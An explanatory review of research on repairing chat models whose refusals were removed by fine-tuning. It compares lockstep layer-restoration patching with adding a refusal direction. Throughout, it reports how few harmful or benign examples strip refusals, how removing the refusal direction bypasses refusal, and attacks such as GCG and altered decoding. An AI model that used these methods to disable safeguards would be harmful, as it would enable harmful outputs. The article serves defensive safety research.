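# Restoring patched layers versus adding a refusal direction to repair a fine-tuned model's lost refusals

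## What does a model lose when fine-tuning removes its refusals?

A chat model refuses when it turns down a request that could cause harm, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it its knowledge and fluency, and then train it further on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Anyone who has the finished model, or can send data to a fine-tuning service, can train it again for their own purpose. This extra training, called fine-tuning, can remove the refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

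Training the model to refuse again is one remedy. Two others change the model's internal state while it runs. One restores the original model's state at chosen layers, and the other adds a single direction to the state. Restoring layers requires a search for the right ones, and it is not obvious that the search leads to a better repair. The answer depends partly on what fine-tuning removed.

### Layers, hidden states and the two repairs

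A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, carries a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and researchers call this vector the residual stream or hidden state. It passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model from Meta on which much of the evidence rests. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, write the step at layer l as

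xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and mₗ from the MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding matrix) turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside those modules. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting matrix as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is the dimension they share and α is a fixed scale. Practitioners call the trained addition an adapter.

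From here on, the clean model is the original safety-trained model, and the damaged model is the same model after fine-tuning has removed some or all of its refusals. Someone who has both models can discard an adapter that carries only harm, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out. A repair is worth having when the fine-tuning also taught the model something its owner wants to keep.

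Layer restoration replaces the damaged model's hidden state at one or more layers with the clean model's hidden state, or an approximation of it. Researchers find those layers by copying in the clean state one layer at a time and measuring how much refusal returns.

Refusal steering adds a multiple of one vector, the refusal direction, to the damaged model's hidden state. The direction is the difference between a model's average hidden state on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones, so it can be calculated once and reused for every prompt.

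### How little training it takes

To remove refusals, Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune six models from four families on between 5 and 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The clean models refused 91 to 100% of a sample from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. After training on 100 examples, none refused more than 6%. Five examples were enough to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to between 0 and 5%. OLMo-2-7B still refused 10 to 18% of requests after 25 examples, and neither five nor ten examples were enough to remove OLMo-2-13B's refusals.

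Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then used GPT-4o mini as a judge to measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared the released model with two versions they had given extra safety training.

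| Version of the model | Attack success before | After 100 benign examples, full fine-tuning | After 100 benign examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |

The 85.7% figure comes from full fine-tuning of one version of Llama, and LoRA on the same data did considerably less damage. Choosing the benign examples carefully did not prevent the loss of refusals. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety, attack success under full fine-tuning still exceeded 52% in every version of Llama.

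Full fine-tuning at these settings damages more than refusal. The version that reached 85.7% also fell from 66.5 to 52.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the LoRA-trained version scored 67.5. The paper describes this loss of general ability as comparatively mild, which is a generous reading. A repair aimed only at refusal would leave the rest of the damage in place.

### Harmful prompts still stand apart

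Perhaps a damaged model complies with harmful requests because its hidden states no longer separate them from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that scores how harmful a prompt is from the model's hidden state. They trained it on the clean model's last-token hidden states for 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, then froze it and applied it to the damaged model's states on the same prompts. They did this at four depths in each of six models, with three separate attacks per model, which makes 72 cells.

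The usual measure for such a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. After 100 harmful training examples, the frozen probe scored between 0.750 and 0.995. A classifier that used only which words the prompts contained scored between 0.834 and 0.846, and the probe scored higher than it in 67 of the 72 cells.

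The probe's decision threshold did much worse. Lee and colleagues kept the threshold that had separated harmful from benign in the clean model, and its accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cells, where chance was 50%. This is compatible with the AUROC result because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If all the scores shift by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but the old threshold can misclassify many of them. The damaged models' scores had shifted in roughly this way, and the larger the shift, the less accurate the old threshold was (rank correlation of −0.80).

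A new threshold recovers part of the probe's lost accuracy but does not make the model refuse anything. The team set the threshold using only benign prompts, so that 95% of them scored below it, and got accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97 across four models. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because the probe had been trained on the same prompts. On unseen prompts, tested only with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 using the prompts' words alone. The new threshold raised average accuracy on these prompts (with both classes weighted equally) from 0.602 to 0.713.

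A control experiment also weakens the finding considerably. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse, and found AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions of the same models. Most of the separation therefore comes from ordinary pretraining. A model that has never learned to refuse would do nearly as well on the test, so a damaged model that passes it may have kept nothing from its safety training.

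*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports similar evidence. Probes trained on base models ranked prompts about as well when applied to distilled reasoning and chat models derived from them, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful, so they respond partly to alarming vocabulary.

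Other groups have found the separation intact after heavier attacks. Tian and colleagues trained three models on 300 harmful pairs each. The models then complied with 97 to 98% of harmful requests in a security benchmark, yet newly trained probes still scored above 0.97 in the late layers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) locates harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction. Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples left the paper's measure of harmfulness almost unchanged while the model began to comply. The model itself generated the training answers while steered away from refusal, so this attack was fairly gentle.

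The exception is Leong and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples and applied probes from the clean model. The probes worked well in the middle layers, but their performance dropped sharply above layer 19. This may differ from Tian and colleagues' result because a frozen probe fails when the relevant direction changes, while a newly trained probe can adjust. But Lee and colleagues also used frozen probes, which still worked at layers 19 and 24 of a later Llama model, so separability in the upper layers probably depends on the model and the attack.

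### Refusal rises, and compliance rises higher

A probe can show that information is present without showing that it affects the reply. The logit lens gives evidence closer to the reply. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the hidden state after an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. This shows which tokens the state already favours.

Guo and colleagues applied it at the position where the reply begins. They fixed one set of tokens that open refusals and another that open compliant answers, and at each layer subtracted the highest compliance logit from the highest refusal logit. A positive margin means that the refusal logit is higher. In the clean model (here the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples), the refusal logit grew through the late layers and ended higher than the compliance logit. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples,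 the refusal logit still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit started to rise earlier and rose more, and the margin never became positive.

This is better evidence than the probe that something specific to refusal survives, because it concerns the tokens of an actual refusal. But it is only a correlation, averaged over prompts and limited to the first token. The comparison also covers only those two models, and without the same curve for a base model, we cannot tell how much of the rise is due to safety training.

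Fine-tuning on harmful data seems to weaken refusal directly, as well as making compliance more likely. Leong and colleagues compared first-token logits before and after their ten-example attack. The logit for "Sorry" fell by 10.3, and among the refusal-like tokens whose logits fell, the average drop was 7.0. Tokens that typically open a helpful answer, such as "Here", rose by 4.1 on average. The idea that the refusal signal stays intact but is outweighed by compliance fits benign fine-tuning better than it fits a deliberate attack.

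### Why refusal might return without relearning

To refuse the right requests, a model must represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, and that difference must lead to a refusal. If fine-tuning had destroyed this difference, any repair would have to teach the model again what counts as harmful. The probe results suggest that the difference mostly survives, and the logit lens suggests that part of its link to refusal does too. A repair might then only have to shift the model's preference back toward refusing, which a change to the hidden state could plausibly do. Patching experiments support this directly. Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both copied clean states into damaged models and saw refusal, or the preference for refusal tokens, return.

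The speed of recovery fits this account. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to 0% after the 100-example benign fine-tune, and fifty after a fine-tune on 5,000 examples. They also tried forcing each reply to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which involves no training and cannot teach a model what is harmful. This reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

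Supplying the first words of a refusal works much less well after harmful fine-tuning. Leong and colleagues gave the damaged models openings of up to 50 tokens from the clean model's own refusals, and the models still produced about half as many unsafe replies as they did without an opening. Tian and colleagues saw a similar result without forcing the opening. For 32 harmful requests, their damaged model put a probability of at least 0.9 on starting with a refusal, yet 22 of the replies went on to harmful content. A repair that restores only the first few words of a refusal may therefore restore very little safety, at least against an attacker who trained the model on harmful answers.

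### Counting refusals

Whether a model's refusals have returned depends on how refusal is measured. Lee and colleagues count a reply as a "coherent refusal" if its first 400 characters contain a phrase from a fixed list (such as "I cannot" or "I apologize") and its perplexity under the clean model is below 50. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The limit is meant to exclude gibberish, but it still admits replies that repeat one refusal phrase over and over, because such repetition is highly predictable. The team found 1,273 such replies among 28,417 coherent refusals. Nine in ten came from one control condition in their steering experiments, so the flaw matters most for the steering half of the comparison.

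The second measure is a harm classifier. Lee and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta trained to label replies as safe or unsafe. A reply rated safe is not always a refusal, so both measures are needed. The two gave conflicting results on 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful prompts, or roughly one in ten. In 8,917 of those cases, Llama-Guard rated the reply safe although it contained no refusal phrase.

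Some of these replies amount to refusals without the usual wording. One Llama model, told to write a program that steals information from a company's database, repeated the request and added that it was highly illegal and unethical. An answer can also be rated safe because it is too vague to be useful. Refusal rates and safety ratings can therefore differ greatly. When Lee and colleagues let the attack change only the last layer of Qwen2.5-14B, explicit refusal fell from at least 97% to between 7 and 10%, yet Llama-Guard rated no more than 3% of the replies unsafe.

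The opposite error is a reply that opens with a refusal phrase and then does what the user asked. It accounts for only 736 of the disagreements in Lee and colleagues' data, but Tian and colleagues' result shows that it can be common under another attack. Comparisons across papers need care for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues count a refusal wherever a reply contains a listed phrase, while Guo and colleagues calculate attack success rates from the replies that a judge model labels unsafe, so an attack success rate of 60% does not mean that the model refused the other 40% of requests.

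Neither kind of score would reveal a repair that made the model refuse everything. Researchers check for this by measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The usual test is the safe half of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Across twelve of Lee and colleagues' attack runs on three models, the clean versions refused 3.5% of these questions on average and the damaged versions refused none.

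## How does a patching sweep find the layers where refusal can be restored?

Activation patching means running a model while overwriting part of its internal state with the state from another run or model. If the reply changes, the overwritten part can influence it. A patching sweep does this at one layer after another.

### From one model to two

The simplest patching sweep needs only one model. Leong and colleagues used the clean Llama-2-7B-Chat. They wrote 55 harmful instructions, each with a harmless twin that differed in as few words as possible (a question about making a bomb might become one about making a pie). They ran the model on each harmless twin, copied in one token's hidden state from the harmful run, and measured how far this shifted the start of the model's reply from "Sure" toward "Sorry".

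The position that mattered changed with depth. In the early layers it was the harmful word. At about layer 10 it was the start of the template text that follows the instruction, and at about layer 14 it was the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. This traces how a model that still refuses normally comes to refuse, but to find what fine-tuning changed, researchers have to copy states between two models.

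*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), by Prakash and colleagues, introduced this technique as Cross-Model Activation Patching. The paper studies entity tracking rather than safety. It compares a base model with fine-tuned versions that are better at keeping track of things and their properties through a text. All of the models use the same internal mechanism for this, and fine-tuning made it more effective.

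In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), Chen and colleagues applied cross-model patching to safety and extended it from a single prediction to a whole reply. They ran a safer model on the prompt and recorded the activations of selected neurons (single units inside the network). Then they ran a less safe model on the same prompt with those activations copied in. They added the token it predicted to the text and repeated both runs until the reply was complete. The less safe model was an earlier training stage of the safer one, so the experiment gave a model refusals it had not yet fully learned. The same procedure also works for repairing a model that has lost its refusals.

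### Lockstep patching, step by step

Lee and colleagues copy a layer's entire hidden state instead of selected neurons, and they copy it from the clean model into the damaged one. They call the method lockstep patching because the two models move through the same text together. For one prompt and one layer ℓ, it works as follows:

1. The clean model reads the prompt, and the researchers record the output of its layer ℓ for every token.
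2. The damaged model reads the same prompt. When it reaches layer ℓ, the researchers replace its output there with the recorded one. The layers above continue from the clean state, using their own damaged weights.
3. The damaged model picks its highest-scoring next token, and both models receive that token.
4. The clean model processes the token first. Its state at layer ℓ again replaces the damaged model's state.
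5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reply ends or reaches 192 tokens.

Both models have to process the damaged model's reply, because a clean state computed from different text would not fit. The patch also has to continue through the reply, because Tian and colleagues' damaged models often opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content. A patch that affected only the first few words could therefore seem to restore refusal when it hadn't.

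The patch replaces the state of every token, so nothing the damaged model computes in layers 0 to ℓ reaches the reply. The patched model is in effect the clean model through layer ℓ and the damaged model above it. Patching "one layer" therefore undoes the fine-tuning in every layer from 0 to ℓ.

Lee and colleagues compare each patched score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the damaged model's refusal rate with no patch. The ceiling is its refusal rate when it receives the clean state at the last layer. At that point the hybrid consists entirely of clean layers, so the ceiling should match the clean model's own refusal rate, and in practice it does. If R(ℓ) is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses when layer ℓ is patched, the transition depth ℓ* is

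ℓ* = the smallest measured ℓ with R(ℓ) ≥ ½ × R(last layer)

### The jump in Llama-3.1-8B

Lee and colleagues swept three damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each from a separate training run on 100 harmful examples, and scored them on 100 AdvBench prompts. (They number the layers from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth of 32.)

| Layer patched | Share of harmful prompts refused, range over three runs |
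|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| 18 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| 21 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| 27 to 30 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The ceiling is about 0.94, and a layer has to reach half of that, about 0.47, to count. Layer 12 is far below this threshold and layer 15 is well above it, so the transition depth is 15 in all three runs. It is still 15 in every run if the threshold is set at a quarter or three quarters of the ceiling.

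The jump is slightly less abrupt than it looks in the table, because this sweep skipped layers 13 and 14. In the runs that Lee and colleagues used for their control experiments, patching layer 14 brought refusal to between 0.15 and 0.75. The change therefore happens over two or three layers, and its position varies from run to run.

The result at layer 15 is strong evidence that the fine-tuning changes in layers 16 to 31 are not enough by themselves to stop the model from refusing. Those layers still produce a refusal when they receive a clean state. Because the score comes from complete replies, this evidence is stronger than a probe or a first-token logit would provide.

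### Depths in the other models

Lee and colleagues also ran a broader sweep over all six models and five attack sizes, with 40 prompts per run. They give the average transition depth as a fraction of each model's layers, which the table converts to the nearest layer number.

| Model | Number of layers | Smallest attack that removed refusals | Depth after that attack | Depth after 100 examples | Depth after 100 examples, as a share of all layers |
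|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 examples | 12 | 17 | 53% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 32 | 25 examples | 13 | 15 | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 25 examples | 11 | 16 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 5 examples (one run) | 15 | 21 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 10 examples (two runs) | 18 | 31 | 65% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 5 examples | 33 | 39 | 81% |

Llama's depth is 17 here and 15 above because the models come from different training runs. Two runs at 15 and one at 21 would give the average of 17 and the reported spread. OLMo-2-13B's depth also varies, averaging 21 in this set of runs and 19 in each of three others. The sweep tests only eight layers per model, three apart in the 32-layer models and four or five apart in the larger ones, so a difference of a layer or two means little.

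Differences between models are larger than that. In four of the six, restoring roughly the first half of the network is enough. In Yi-1.5-9B, the clean state has to replace about four fifths of the damaged model's computation before refusals return. These results don't provide a general rule that would let someone skip the sweep on a new model.

The transition depth also tends to increase with the size of the attack, though not steadily. In Llama, it is 12 after 5 examples, then 14, 18, 17 and 17 after 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. In all six models, the transition is deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest attack that worked, and it doesn't change between 50 and 100. The six models come from only four families, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. If each family were equally likely to move either way, all four would move deeper by chance one time in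 sixteen (p = 0.0625).

These averages cover 72 of the 99 runs by Lee and colleagues. They dropped 18 because the model still refused more than 20% of harmful prompts after the attack, and nine because the clean model, Mistral-7B, refused only 16 to 18%. Among small attacks, this selection keeps the runs with the most damage, which they note biases the depths upward. The true shift from small to large attacks could be somewhat bigger than the table shows.

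### What the copied state carries

Refusals might return simply because overwriting thousands of numbers in the middle of a calculation disturbs the model and makes it give a stock apology. Lee and colleagues tested this in three ways.

Copying the damaged model's own state back into itself changed nothing, so overwriting has no effect of its own. The next two tests used the clean model as the source but gave it either a harmless prompt or a different harmful prompt from the same batch. The damaged model still had to answer the original harmful request. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B after 100 examples, with ranges over three training runs.

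| Layer patched | Refusal with the clean state from the same prompt | With the state from a different harmful prompt | With the state from a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| 14 | 0.15 to 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.47 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 18 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.47 to 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| 23 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| 27 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.00 |

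As a control, the sweep also patches in clean states from an unrelated harmless prompt. These states are just as foreign to the damaged model, but they never bring refusal above 0.10, which rules out the possibility that any foreign state triggers a stock apology. Restoring refusal requires a state from a clean model reading a harmful prompt.

At layers 18 and 23, the state from another harmful prompt recovers about half as much refusal as the matching state. Part of what the patch supplies thus seems to be common to harmful prompts in general, while the rest depends on the request. That matters for refusal steering, since a single fixed direction can only supply what is common to all prompts. (A rank-one summary, which keeps one direction but lets the amount vary by prompt, is a closer test of how much one direction can carry.)

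The missing half may have another cause, however. In this control, the clean model processes the reply as if it followed a different request, and this mismatch could prevent some refusals that the state would otherwise have produced. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

By layer 27, a patch from any harmful prompt works, even if that prompt doesn't match the one being patched. A plausible reason is that the hidden state this late in the network mostly determines the next word, and refusals of different requests use similar words. If so, patching at layer 27 copies in a refusal that the clean model has already computed. Patching at layer 15 supplies something that the damaged layers still have to turn into a refusal, so it better tests what those layers can do.

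### Why another sweep points to the last layer

Guo and colleagues also patched between clean and damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but they concluded that the final layer is the main cause of lost refusals. They used the two models from their logit-lens test, where the damage came from full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. They replaced the hidden state at a single position, the one that produces the first token of the reply, and again measured the margin between refusal and compliance logits. The effect of patching layer ℓ is

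Effect(ℓ) = (m_patched(ℓ) − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

where m_recipient is the average margin of the model that receives the state, m_donor is that of the model that supplies it, and m_patched(ℓ) is the recipient's margin after the patch. A value of 1 means that the patch transfers the whole difference between the two models. The effect grew with depth and was largest at the final layer, where the clean state restored 96.9% of the margin.

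A score near 100% at that layer is almost guaranteed, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after it. If those were identical in both models, the patched model would produce the clean model's logits and the score would be exactly 100%. Full fine-tuning can change both components, which presumably accounts for the missing 3.1%. The final state also contains everything that all 32 layers have added, so copying it cannot show which layers made the difference. The score would be near 100% even if the fine-tuning had done all its damage in layer 3.

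The reverse test has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues put the damaged model's final hidden state into the clean model, and the refusal margin turned negative. The damaged model's own margin was negative, and a clean model that receives its last hidden state can do little except reproduce that margin. The result is therefore weak evidence for their claim that the final-layer state is necessary for refusal.

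The low effect of patching earlier layers seems to conflict with the jump Lee and colleagues found at layer 15. Much of the conflict probably comes from the method. Guo and colleagues patch one token position and leave the rest of the prompt as it was. Attention modules in the layers above then read the damaged states of all the other tokens, which can undo the patch. Lockstep patching leaves no damaged states at the patched layer. The two groups also study different damage (full fine-tuning on harmless data versus LoRA on harmful data), so the late layers may matter more in one case than in the other. Running both methods on the same damaged model would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this.

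Guo and colleagues have separate evidence for the late layers. They measured how sharply the probability of a correct refusal responds to small changes in each weight matrix. After the benign fine-tune, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP, compared with about 1.2-fold for a set of science questions. This suggests that refusal had become unusually fragile in that part of the network, but it does not establish that the changes there removed the refusals.

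Late peaks are common in layer-by-layer patching of refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse by three methods and patched between harmful and harmless prompts within each trained model. The effect peaked in the late layers in every case. Here too, fewer layers remain to counteract a later patch, so the peak alone is weak evidence that refusal is located in the late layers. The depth at which the effect first becomes large, which Lee and colleagues measure as the transition depth, is more useful.

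### Where refusal returns is not where the damage is

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying a clean state into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether that state is sufficient to restore it, while copying a corrupted state into a healthy run tests whether the original state was necessary. Even a careful sweep for layers that restore refusal tests only sufficiency, because it patches in the first direction.

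The guide illustrates the difference with a small circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace", where an attention head passes "Nobel" to a neuron that also takes "Peace" as input. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring the behaviour back, so the sufficiency test finds only the neuron. The necessity test finds the neuron, the head and the two words, because breaking any of them breaks the behaviour. A sufficiency test can therefore miss parts that matter when a later part's output already includes their contribution.

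A lockstep sweep from clean to damaged tests whether patching a given layer is sufficient to restore refusal, which is why every layer past the transition works about as well as the transition itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching any of layers 18, 21, 24 and 27 restores refusal, and the sweep doesn't identify one of them as the place where refusal is computed. The transition depth is best read as the minimum number of layers, counting from the bottom, that must be clean before the rest can refuse.

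Patching fails to restore refusal at layer 12 and succeeds at layer 15, but this doesn't prove that the damage lies in layers 13 to 15. The layer 12 patch leaves layers 13 to 31 damaged, while the layer 15 patch leaves only layers 16 to 31 damaged. Also having clean layers 13 to 15 is enough to restore refusal, but the damage they compensate for may be spread over many layers above them. The sweep also doesn't show that the damage in the lower layers was harmless, since every patch removes it.

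Lee and colleagues measured where fine-tuning had changed the weights and found a poor match with the transition depth. In each of four models, they located the depth below which three quarters of the total weight change (by squared size) lay. This depth increased in all four models between 50 and 100 examples, while the average transition depth stayed the same. They also located the last layer at which the clean model adds to its refusal direction. That layer was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two, and the rank correlation between the two depths was zero.

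They also ran necessity tests on models in which the attack could change only the upper layers. In Tulu-3-8B-DPO, with layers 0 to 15 protected from the attack, they copied the damaged state into the clean model. Refusal fell from 1.00 to between 0.88 and 0.90 at layer 16, to between 0.28 and 0.47 at layer 17, and to between 0.12 and 0.25 at layer 18. Patching the clean state into the damaged model put the transition at layer 17, so the two directions agree here. On Llama they added a control that Guo and colleagues' reverse test lacks, a donor fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. Patching in its state at the last few layers left refusal between 0.70 and 0.85, while the harmfully trained donor's state reduced it to 0.00. The drop therefore comes mainly from what the donor learned, although the harmless donor's state also removed some refusals.

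A layer where a repair works is also not necessarily the best place for one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, makes this point about factual knowledge. Researchers often confirm that they have located a fact by editing the model there and checking that its answers change. A successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or that an edit elsewhere would have worked less well, and for facts, the layer that patching picks out is not the best one to edit. The equivalent test for refusal is to protect the located layers and check whether the model stays safe when the attacker tries again, which cannot be determined from a sweep.

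### How the choice of measure shapes the answer

Results also depend on the metric and on what replaces the original state. Lee and colleagues take this warning from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, and both their own results and those of Guo and colleagues illustrate it. A first-token margin can rise steadily with depth while the model still complies, because the reply changes only when the margin crosses zero. A refusal rate counts each reply as either a refusal or not, so it can jump within three layers even if the underlying signal grows smoothly. This may partly explain the sharp transition in Llama.

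The choice of replacement matters most in necessity tests, where researchers have to decide what a "broken" state looks like. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, replaces each neuron's activation with its average on safe prompts. The more common method is to set the activation to zero, but this can put the model in a state that it never reaches in normal use and cause errors that may have nothing to do with safety. The study compares the effect of its replacement with that of 300 control neurons. It also repeats the search after each round because other neurons can take over from the disabled ones, which can make an important component look dispensable in a single test.

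Lockstep patching avoids part of this problem because it copies in a state that the clean model produced for the same text. But the damaged layers above did not receive that state during fine-tuning, and how well they process it may depend on how much fine-tuning changed them. This is another reason to expect the transition depth to vary with the attack.

The averages also don't show what happens to individual requests. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark built from 400 manually checked cases in which a model answered a harmful prompt, tests whether a patch that fixes one such failure also works on paraphrases and translations of the same request, and whether it leaves responses to similar-looking harmless prompts unchanged. A sweep scored only on AdvBench measures neither. Two layers that both restore 93% of refusals could differ on both counts, and the transition depth would not help choose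 between them.

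## How does adding a refusal direction bring refusals back?

Basic refusal steering adds the same vector for any text, so it does not need the clean model while it runs. Layer restoration does need the clean model, or an approximation of it, because the state it copies depends on the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, that state is 4,096 numbers for every token.

### The difference between two averages

Most refusal steering follows *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its hidden state at one layer and one token position, and averaged the states within each group. If μ stands for an average, the refusal direction is

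r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

and steering replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αr

where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues used α = 1, which makes the push as long as the gap between the two averages. They added r only at the layer it came from, but at every token.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the clean model's average was (4, 6) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5. A state's position along r is its dot product with r, divided by 5. The harmful average lies at 7.2 and the harmless average at 2.2. When the damaged model reads a harmful request, its state is (2, 3), which lies at 3.6, closer to the harmless average. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the state to (3.5, 5), at 6.1. With α = 1 it moves to (5, 7), at 8.6, which is past the harmful average.

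Adding r shifts harmless prompts in the same way. With α = 1, a harmless prompt at (1, 2) moves to (4, 6), the harmful average. Arditi and colleagues deliberately caused this shift by adding r while chat models answered 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

Adding the direction is enough to cause refusal in a model whose safety training is intact. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, but did not try to repair a fine-tuned one. The yoga reply suggests that the direction contains some judgement of danger as well as a tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their directions remains unclear.

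### Steering has a search of its own

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different r. Arditi and colleagues considered every layer at every chat-template token after the user's instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they kept out of the averages.

To save time, they did not generate replies. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens that usually open a refusal, called the total P, and used the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), as a refusal score. A score above zero means that a refusal opening is more likely than not. Each candidate then received three measurements:

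- The bypass score is the average refusal score on harmful prompts when the model runs with the candidate removed. Removing a direction means subtracting each hidden state's component along it, at every layer and token.
- The induce score is the average refusal score on harmless prompts when the candidate is added.
- The KL score is the amount by which removing the candidate changes the first-token probabilities on harmless prompts.

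They discarded candidates that had an induce score of zero or less, had a KL score of 0.1 or more, or came from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just encode a word such as "I". From the rest, they chose the one with the lowest bypass score. In Llama-3 8B, it came from layer 12, at the marker that ends the user's turn.

The layer and token position that give the best refusal direction vary between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used the same method on three newer models and found the best directions at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B, each at a different token position.

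This search has the wrong objective for a repair, though, because it ranks candidates by how well removing them suppresses refusal and requires only that adding them make refusal more likely than not. The direction chosen for Llama-3 8B had an induce score of 7.7, but the one for Llama-3 70B scored 0.126, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%. A search that ranked candidates by induce score might well have picked a different one.

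In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from Llama-3-8B with a direction from layer 12 but induced it at layer 16. They also searched for the smallest strength, α, that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a limit. With directions scaled to length 1, α was 2.5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma-2-9B, so a value that works in one model is a poor guide to the value another needs.

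Steering therefore requires choosing a layer, a token position and a strength. Relying on a first-token score to choose them is risky because a damaged model can open with a refusal and still comply, so candidate repairs should be tested at least once on complete replies.

### Whose direction, and at which layer?

Repairing a damaged model also involves choosing between the clean model's refusal direction and the damaged model's own, which can come from different layers. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared the options on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. The selection procedure picked layer 14 and the last prompt token in the clean model, and layer 13 and the fifth-to-last token in the damaged one.

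The team strengthened each direction at each layer by slightly changing the layer's weights. They then measured attack success on 100 AdvBench requests in four settings. The GCG attack searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. In the altered-decoding attacks, the attacker changes how the model picks its next token, with or without the usual chat template around the request.

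| Direction | Layer | GCG | Altered decoding, no template | Altered decoding, with template | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | 18.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
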